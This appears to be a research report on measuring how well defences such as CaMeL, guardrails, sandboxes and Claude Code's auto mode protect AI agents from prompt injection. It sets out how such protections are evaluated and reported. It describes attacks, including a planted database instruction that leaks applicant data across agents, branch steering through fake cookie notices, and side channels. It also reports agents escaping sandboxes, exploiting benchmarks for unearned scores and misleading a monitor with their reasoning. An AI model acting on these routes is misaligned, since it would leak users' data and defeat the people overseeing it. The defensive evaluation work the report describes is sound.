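*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, it solved 77% of the benchmark's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. (Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67%, probably from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.)

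A loss of seven points is modest, but later tests found larger ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates industrial tasks to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner has to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool's output shows that the task needs one, but CaMeL can take only the steps already in its program.

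This is a bigger problem for agents that operate a screen, where a cookie notice or a moved button can disrupt the plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out alternatives in advance. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system retained at most 57% of frontier models' performance, although some small open models did better with it than without it.

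Some loss of usefulness is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs intentionally restrict agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues try to reduce unnecessary losses by checking the whole plan before any tool runs, so a plan that lacks a required approval fails immediately and the planner can repair it. Their method also rejects some safe plans because it only approximates how loops will run.

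### Attacks that CaMeL doesn't stop

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to groups of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database, and the coordinator included a summary of the results in its request to the third agent, which handled messaging. Each agent followed its own rules, but the third treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

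The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data separately between agents. They then tested both versions on MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo for groups of agents, running 949 attacks per model with CaMeL's data policies turned off.

| | Ordinary tasks completed, no CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
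| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

With the fix, no attack succeeded against any model. But the middle column is still the best argument for measuring the agent as well, because CaMeL prevented about 36 attacks in 100 for GPT-4.1 and none for GPT-5.5. A company has to know how often attacks succeed without CaMeL before it can judge whether the protection is worth the lost tasks.

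Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low rate is probably due to incompetence, since it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks, so general caution may explain part of its result. Those refusals are hard to reconcile with the 69.1% in the table, unless they come from different runs. The public version of Fable 5 also has extra safeguards, so the 1.5% may not measure the model alone.

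GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate does not justify doing without CaMeL either. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, and other attacks succeeded against the same model in Gray Swan's benchmark.

Other attacks work within CaMeL's plan. Foerster and colleagues call one kind *branch steering*. For example, an attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the reader directs the agent to click on it. The agent is still following its plan, because the plan includes closing cookie notices. A policy cannot easily prevent this, since a click has no fixed meaning, and they expect any defence to be probabilistic. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the tools and websites available to each branch, which should at least reduce the damage.

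CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it would not help someone tricked into pasting in a malicious prompt. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that it does not check what the agent tells the user. A planted line in an email could end up in the summary and persuade the user to forward the files by hand. They also describe side channels. For example, the number of times a program repeats a harmless request can reveal a secret. The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter labels everything correctly, but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can miss cases in which untrusted data affects a value only indirectly.

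Several of these gaps depend on how easily hostile text fools the reader. With CaMeL, it matters much less whether the reader obeys planted commands, but it still matters whether its reports are honest and accurate. A model-only test for a CaMeL system should therefore measure how often hostile text makes the reader report something false.

### Harm through permitted actions

Fixed rules can't stop an agent from misusing the actions they allow. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that a rule can keep an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from telling an approved one too much. An agent that books restaurants has to send them some details about the user, and it might include a medical condition they don't need to know about. Oversharing can happen without an attacker, and so can the damaging shortcuts the agent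 took in some AgentCanary tasks. Fixed rules can't prevent those shortcuts either when they use permissions the task requires, as when an assistant needs permission to delete mail in order to tidy an inbox.

The agent's own security matters even if the rules never fail. Suppose the rules block 90% of attacks, and the other 10% use only permitted actions. If a model complies with 30% of attacks of both kinds, 3% of attacks succeed. If it complies with 1%, only 0.1% succeed. An attacker who learns the rules will ask only for permitted actions, and the success rates will then rise to 30% and 1%, the same as without the rules.

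Supporters of outside defences can reply that the rules should be better. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for one network command. An attacker could plant an instruction to leak secrets through that command. A tighter permission, or a rule that tracked where the secrets came from, would have prevented this whatever the model did.

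That answer works for the network command, but less well for the medical condition. Christodorescu and colleagues concede that terms such as "sensitive" depend on context, and that nobody has a reliable way to turn a user's wishes into a formal policy. If a language model writes the policy, the policy may be wrong even if it is enforced perfectly. Tran and colleagues would send the difficult cases to a context-aware check outside the agent. If that check uses a model, it is another learned defence and can fail as the 12 in Nasr's study did, so evaluators need to measure it too.

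### When the barrier is missing or broken

Outside defences are dependable only when properly installed and configured. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) ran the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, in four harnesses and tried 16 attacks on each. They used recommended settings where possible and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three tries. All 16 worked in OpenClaw, 11 in NemoClaw, and 7 each in Nanobot and IronClaw, although one attack did not apply to Nanobot and four to IronClaw.

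Five of the attacks tested sandboxing. All five succeeded in OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. All five failed in Nanobot, but only after the researchers turned on its sandbox, which is also off by default. In IronClaw and NemoClaw, small mistakes let one of the five through. A company that moved this model from one harness to another could lose most of its protection.

These results also support the case for outside security. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and a Gemini 2.5 model, both models carried out most of them without objecting, though some requests needed rewording. GPT-5.5 had resisted every injection attack in MultiAgentDojo, but that did not stop it from carrying out these requests. Many of them were ordinary chat messages from someone allowed to talk to the agent, which gave the model less reason for suspicion.

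The sandbox failures of 2026 led to a similar disagreement. In OpenAI's case, the agents got around network restrictions by misusing a shared service for downloading software packages. Christodorescu and colleagues reject the conclusion that sufficiently capable models will escape from any sandbox. They say this one had an unguarded route out, which a better sandbox would have closed. They are probably right about that sandbox, but they also say that engineers should treat the model as a potential attacker of the barrier itself. How strong the barrier has to be then depends on how capable the model is and how persistently it looks for a way out, which only tests of the agent can show.

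In the extreme case, the developer releases the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them gets the effects of the model's training, but none of the developer's classifiers, sandboxes or approval prompts. The new operator may add good defences or none. The developer can offer all of these operators only results from testing the model alone, and even those stop applying once someone retrains the model.

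### Three views of where security belongs

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted computer user, and the software around the model to the operating system's kernel, which must enforce its rules whatever the user does. Tran and colleagues move enforcement to the agent's connections. A separate program, called a sidecar, intercepts every message and tool call, and can allow it, remove part of it, block it or ask the user. The agent needs specific permission to contact anyone. The sidecar covers traffic between agents, the weak point in the three-agent CaMeL system, but Tran and colleagues present it as a reference design and report no tests.

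The Frontier Model Forum treats training as one of several layers of defence. It agrees that security should not rest on detection alone, but doubts that fixed rules alone can balance security with usefulness, and recommends adding classifiers. It assigns responsibility for each layer to whoever controls it. Developers train the model and anticipate how people will deploy it, deployers supply sandboxes and monitoring, and users decide how much access to grant.

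All three groups want some enforcement that the agent cannot override, and none objects to making models more resistant. They differ on how far security may depend on learned judgement. Pirch and colleagues want protection that still works when the model is completely compromised. Tran and colleagues accept context-aware judgements if they come from outside the agent, and the Forum accepts learned defences both inside and outside the model.

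The operating-system view seems right for actions that a clear rule can forbid, such as reading another user's files. An evaluator can test such a rule with an agent that always complies with the attacker, and the real model's good behaviour adds little protection. The Forum's view fits better for actions that may be helpful or harmful depending on the context, such as sending an email. Part of the protection then has to come from the agent's judgement, so evaluators have to measure how good that judgement is.

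### Which result serves which decision

| Decision | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Whether new training made a model more resistant | Model-only |
| Which models to consider for a new agent | Model-only |
| Whether to release a model's weights | Model-only |
| Whether to use a finished product as supplied | Whole-system |
| Whether a product is secure enough to launch | Whole-system |
| Whether to add or remove a defence | Both |
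| Whether to change the model behind existing defences | Both |
| Whether to give an agent more access or less supervision | Both |
| How strong a sandbox a test needs | Both |

A whole-system result is enough for someone who will use the product exactly as the evaluators tested it. A model that depends heavily on its guardrail may be acceptable to that user if the guardrail is always on.

Model-only results matter when the defences are unknown or don't exist yet. A company building an agent can use these results to shortlist models, but it will still need to test the whole system before launch, because NRT-Bench suggests that the same guardrails can protect one model much better than another.

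A company needs results for both the agent alone and the whole system before it changes a defence. Before removing approval prompts, for instance, it should know how often the agent attempts something harmful and how many of those attempts only the prompts stop. A perfect whole-system record with the prompts in place shows neither number. The company also needs both results when it changes the model, because a more resistant model may make some defences unnecessary, while a more capable one may find ways around defences that stopped its predecessor.

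More access or less supervision can turn a harmless failure into a serious one. If the email assistant can only read mail, a planted instruction to delete everything has no effect, and a test of the whole system gives a perfect result even if the model tries to obey. Once the assistant has permission to delete messages, the same attempt could delete the mail. Testing the model alone could have revealed the problem before anyone granted that permission.

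If a test might be dangerous, the evaluator should measure the version of the model that will run in the sandbox, often one without its product safeguards. A result from the released product would understate what the sandbox has to withstand. The evaluator should also test the sandbox and any shared services the agent can reach before running the model there.

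## How should an evaluation be run and reported?

Suppose the company behind the email assistant is deciding whether to keep a guardrail that checks each tool call before it runs, and whether to replace its current model, A, with a newer one, B. Both decisions need results for the agent alone and for the whole system. The evaluator should settle most of the evaluation's details before running any attacks, because it is easy to pick a flattering definition of success after seeing the results.

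### Boundary, threat and defences

The evaluator first writes down which components count as the agent. Here the agent is the model, the system prompt and the harness, and the guardrail is the external defence under study.

The evaluator should next define the threat. For example, the attacker is an outsider who wants a private file to reach an outside address. The attacker can send the user one email containing any text, but cannot type into the chat or change the harness. The evaluator should also state how many tries the attacker gets and what the attacker knows about the guardrail, since both affect the result. A program should be able to check whether the attack succeeded, for instance by whether the test mail server accepted a message with text from a private file to an outside address.

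Then the evaluator lists every defence that could act during the test, no matter who operates that defence, and marks each one "on", "off" or "unknown". For the email assistant, the list includes the spam filter, the guardrail, the confirmation prompt and any safeguards at the model provider's endpoint. The provider's safeguards will often be "unknown", so a result reported for the model alone may include their effect.

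The list should also state what each defence checks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. It found a considerably higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because the agent could make changes by editing files, which auto mode didn't monitor. Ambiguous requests should produce more misses than ordinary ones, but unmonitored file edits are a gap however hard the requests are, and an entry that read only "auto mode: on" wouldn't show that gap.

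The report should also give versions and dates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex as both stood on July 17. By publication on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of its defence.

### Containment that stays on

The evaluator will switch off the guardrail and invite attacks, so something else has to prevent real harm. For the email assistant, this means using fake files, a mail server that accepts messages but delivers none, and a network with no route to the internet. This containment is separate from the defences being studied and must stay in place when the guardrail is removed.

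It is safest if the defences under study and the containment around the evaluation share nothing. If one settings file controls both the guardrail and the network block, a single mistake can disable both. The containment should run on separate machines under a separate account, and preferably someone other than the evaluator should manage it. When the sandbox itself is the defence under study, a second sandbox has to surround it, as in Siren.

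In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had removed the models' cyber safeguards on purpose, but the containment was missing by mistake. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* draws a checklist from these incidents and OpenAI's:

- State the objective and scope.
- List the tools, credentials and routes out of the environment.
- Test those routes before the run.
- Keep network logs and transcripts.
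- Decide who can pause the test, who escalates a problem and who notifies anyone affected.

Testing the routes is the step most likely to have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration. For the email assistant, the evaluator could send a message from inside the test environment to an outside address and check that it does not arrive. This test is worth repeating after every configuration change.

Some agents need stronger containment than others. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a test environment must be more secure than the target the agent is supposed to attack. They illustrate this with BrokenBench, a fictional benchmark in which an agent looks for flaws in programs while the answers are stored on the host machine. An agent that gains control of the host can read the answers and get a perfect score without analysing any programs. Escaping from a container on an ordinary Linux machine may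 well be easier than finding a flaw in cryptographic software that experts have already checked carefully. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend isolation enforced by hardware, separate privileges for the agent and the answers, and a check that the agent did the task.

BrokenBench is invented, but real evaluations have the same problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit that found agents could exploit every task on some benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Anthropic reports that an outside testing partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment, though it rated the incident low severity.

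The standard "more secure than the target" is hard to verify because security has no single scale. As a rough substitute, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving an agent a computing budget and telling it to cheat. If it can't compromise the environment with, say, $10,000 of computing, and the real tasks cost less than that, the scores are more likely to reflect ability. They don't call this a guarantee, and the result is weak evidence about a stronger agent, so each new model needs a new attempt. The email assistant's job doesn't involve breaking into anything, so a better standard for its containment is that it holds against the most capable model in the test with every other defence off.

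### Canary values and outside logs

A *canary value* is a random string hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. Abdelnabi and colleagues borrow the idea from computer security. If an agent reproduces the string, it has reached a part of the environment it was not meant to see, and the evaluator should not trust its score.

The email test can plant random strings, called canaries, for two purposes. A different canary in each private file shows which file leaked when an attack succeeds. Others, placed on the host machine and among the scoring program's files, should never turn up, and if one does, the containment has failed and the test should stop. A canary's absence is much weaker evidence than its presence, because an agent can read a file without repeating its contents.

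The evaluator therefore also needs logs of what the model received, what it tried to do and what took effect. A gateway like Han's can record the first two, and the mail server's log shows which messages it accepted. An attempt that appears in the gateway's log but had no effect may be a failure that the guardrail blocked, or the agent may have made a mistake, so the evaluator needs the guardrail's log to tell which.

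Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend recording the agent's code, tool calls and file access with software that runs outside the agent's environment. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox might be able to change any log kept inside it. They describe reading the agent's reasoning as the simplest form of monitoring, but Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor, so reasoning shouldn't be the only record.

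Evaluators also need to search their logs thoroughly. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. It missed a set of runs that had internet access, including the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A second search scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This review found no further cases of similar severity. An alarm on any connection to an outside address would probably have detected the incidents faster.

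In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its first search covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. These are good questions to ask about any evaluation that reports a search of its logs.

### Four configurations

The email test needs at least four configurations: models A and B, each with the guardrail on and off. Testing only A would show what the guardrail does for the current product, but not whether it would still help with a different model. The harness, attacks and ordinary tasks stay the same in every configuration. If the guardrail is one stage of a larger defence, replacing its output with a constant is safer than deleting it, for the reasons BARBICAN illustrated.

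Anthropic published results in nearly this form for browser agents at the time of Claude Opus 4.5. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the reported rates count only attacks that the model encountered.

| | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
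| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards cut the rate by about 22% for the two Sonnet models. For Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the drop was so small that it could have been chance, even though each figure came from at least 2,200 attempts. The improved safeguards cut the rate by 80% to 86% for all four models. The last column alone shows that Opus 4.5 was the safest choice, but not that the safeguards accounted for most of its low rate. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards had a lower rate (2.0%) than Opus 4.5 with no safeguards (8.0%).

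### Replay first, then adapt

The evaluator runs the same fixed set of attacks against all four configurations. The attacks should come from several models, or from one that isn't in the test, so that they don't disadvantage A or B. The same attack may fail once and succeed the next time, so Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend running each case repeatedly and reporting the worst results and the spread as well as the average.

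Replaying the same attacks also shows how far two defences overlap. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once per session, replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers had caught only 6 of those, or 5%. Adding these reviewers behind auto mode would therefore have helped even less than their 13.6% suggests. (The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.)

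Next, an adaptive attacker targets each configuration separately, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback each time. When the guardrail is on, the attacker has to find an attack that gets past it as well as fooling the model. An evaluator who adapts attacks to the unprotected model and then replays them against the protected one will probably overestimate how much the guardrail helps.

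Some attacks should stay hidden from whoever improves the defences. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These results are better evidence of improvement than success on the shared attacks would have been.

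A fixed set also becomes less informative as developers tune their models to it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set for comparisons over time and adding a second set that evaluators update regularly.

### Attempts, blocks and lost work

Suppose the evaluator runs 300 fixed attacks, each in its own scenario, and 100 ordinary tasks on each configuration. These are invented results:

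| | Agent attempted the attack | Attempt failed by itself | Guardrail blocked it | Files left | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, guardrail off | 60 | 4 | – | 56 | 92 |
| Model A, guardrail on | 58 | 1 | 46 | 11 | 85 |
| Model B, guardrail off | 9 | 0 | – | 9 | 94 |
| Model B, guardrail on | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 90 |

Each model attempted the attack about equally often with the guardrail on and off, so there is no sign that the guardrail changed the model's behaviour. A large difference in the first column would have been a reason not to multiply the two rates.

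The guardrail blocked 79% of model A's attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 88%. It blocked 40% of model B's, but the interval is wider, from 17% to 69%, because B made only ten attempts. A more resistant model makes fewer attempts, so it takes more attacks to measure the guardrail behind it with the same precision.

With model A, the guardrail saves 45 sets of files per 300 attacks but reduces the number of ordinary tasks completed by 7 per 100. With model B, it saves 3 sets of files per 300 attacks and reduces completed tasks by 4 per 100, and both differences could be due to chance. The company would have a strong case for keeping the guardrail with model A. With model B, it should wait for the results of the adaptive attacks before deciding, since they may reveal many more weaknesses for the guardrail to cover.

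An evaluation should measure lost usefulness per task as well as per action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's figure that auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If that rate applied independently to each tool call, a task with 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Many of those tasks would still succeed, because the agent can often find another way, but the user might wait longer.

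### What a zero can rule out

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. The usual upper limit is the highest rate *p* that would still produce a perfect record 5% of the time. For *n* independent scenarios,

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

In the browser tests Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of scenarios an attacker could break is about 2.3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 scenarios without a successful attack, and lowering it to 0.1% would take almost 3,000.

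The upper limit on the attack success rate depends on whether repeated runs of the same scenario are independent. Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If all 720 runs are independent, the upper limit for each model is 0.4%. But if an attack that fails once in a scenario always fails there, the nine repeats add no information, and the limit is 4%, based on 72 scenarios.

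The right limit is usually somewhere between these two. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, then *k* scenarios with *m* runs each are equivalent to roughly *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent runs. The Opus 5 browser results without safeguards give some idea of *ρ*. About 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios, whereas independent attempts would have spread the successes over about 40. That implies a correlation of at least about 0.35. With the same correlation, the 720 runs would be equivalent to about 170 independent runs, and the limit would be 1.7%. The correlation for the commissioned test is unknown, so it is safest to report both 0.4% and 4%.

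That test is also weak evidence about auto mode. When the Claude models ran without it, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which matches 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could hardly improve on that, so the zero is due nearly entirely to the models. The attacks were more informative about OpenAI's defence, because they succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer on.

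These confidence limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer models faced a fixed set. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August a security researcher aimed an attack specifically at Opus 5 in auto mode, and that it worked in three or four of every five runs in small samples. The two results don't contradict each other, because a determined attacker looks for kinds of attack that the test didn't include. This is the main reason to spend part of the budget on adaptive attacks instead of a larger fixed set.

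### How current practice compares

Gray Swan built its prompt injection benchmark with help from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. It reports the chance of a successful attack within 1, 10 and 15 attempts, which is more useful than a single success rate. But the attacks are fixed, so the benchmark covers only the replay part of the procedure.

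Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately about its models and its mitigations. It makes four claims about the models, including that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Two more claims concern whether mitigations such as monitoring and sandboxes would prevent misaligned models from causing catastrophic harm. This resembles multiplying an agent's compliance rate by its defences' miss rate, and the separation makes it easier to see which part of the argument matters most. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its mitigations would prevent a catastrophe if unknown, pervasive misalignment did exist, so most of the reassurance about that case comes from the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

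Both parts of the argument also depend on the assumption that the models probably can't undermine oversight in secret. A model with that ability could do well in alignment tests and also avoid the monitors. Both parts would then be wrong, so multiplying their probabilities of error as if they were independent would understate the risk.

METR published a review of this argument in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the reasoning but couldn't test whether Anthropic's monitors catch what the company says they do. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

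*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluators would examine model alignment, agent monitoring, and security controls and permissions, and test whether agents can bypass those controls. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

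Two early trials suggest that this kind of access helps. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't rerun it under different conditions, as Anthropic did after its own incidents. To separate the agent's contribution from its environment's, embedded evaluators need more than access to logs and staff. They need permission to change the agent or the environment while holding the other fixed.

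### A one-page reporting template

The right-hand column continues the invented email example.

| What to report | Email assistant |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to keep the guardrail, and whether to replace model A with B |
| Boundary of the agent | Model, system prompt and harness |
| Threat | An outsider sends one email and wants a private file; the attacker knows that a guardrail exists |
| Success rule | Test mail server accepts text from a private file, addressed to an outsider |
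| Defence under study | Guardrail on tool calls; doesn't check incoming email |
| Other defences | Spam filter off; confirmation prompt set to approve everything; provider's safeguards unknown |
| Versions and dates | Model, harness and guardrail versions; dates of all runs |
| Test containment | Invented files, mail server that delivers nothing, no internet; separate administrator; routes tested before each configuration |
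| Fixed attacks | 300 scenarios, one run each; attacks tuned on neither A nor B |
| Attempts by the agent | A: 60 off, 58 on. B: 9 off, 10 on |
| Blocked failures | A: 46 of 58. B: 4 of 10 |
| Successful attacks, guardrail on | A: 11 of 300, or 3.7% (95% interval 2.1% to 6.4%). B: 6 of 300, or 2.0% (0.9% to 4.3%) |
| Adaptive attacks | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each, on every configuration; attacker sees whether the guardrail blocked; results per attempt and per scenario |
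| Ordinary tasks completed | A: 92 off, 85 on. B: 94 off, 90 on |
| Excluded runs | Number and reason, including crashes and attacks the agent never read |
| Repeats | Runs per scenario; limits calculated both by run and by scenario |
| Canaries and logs | No host or scoring canary appeared; all network logs checked for outside connections |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the test, what they could access and change, and whether anyone redacted their findings |
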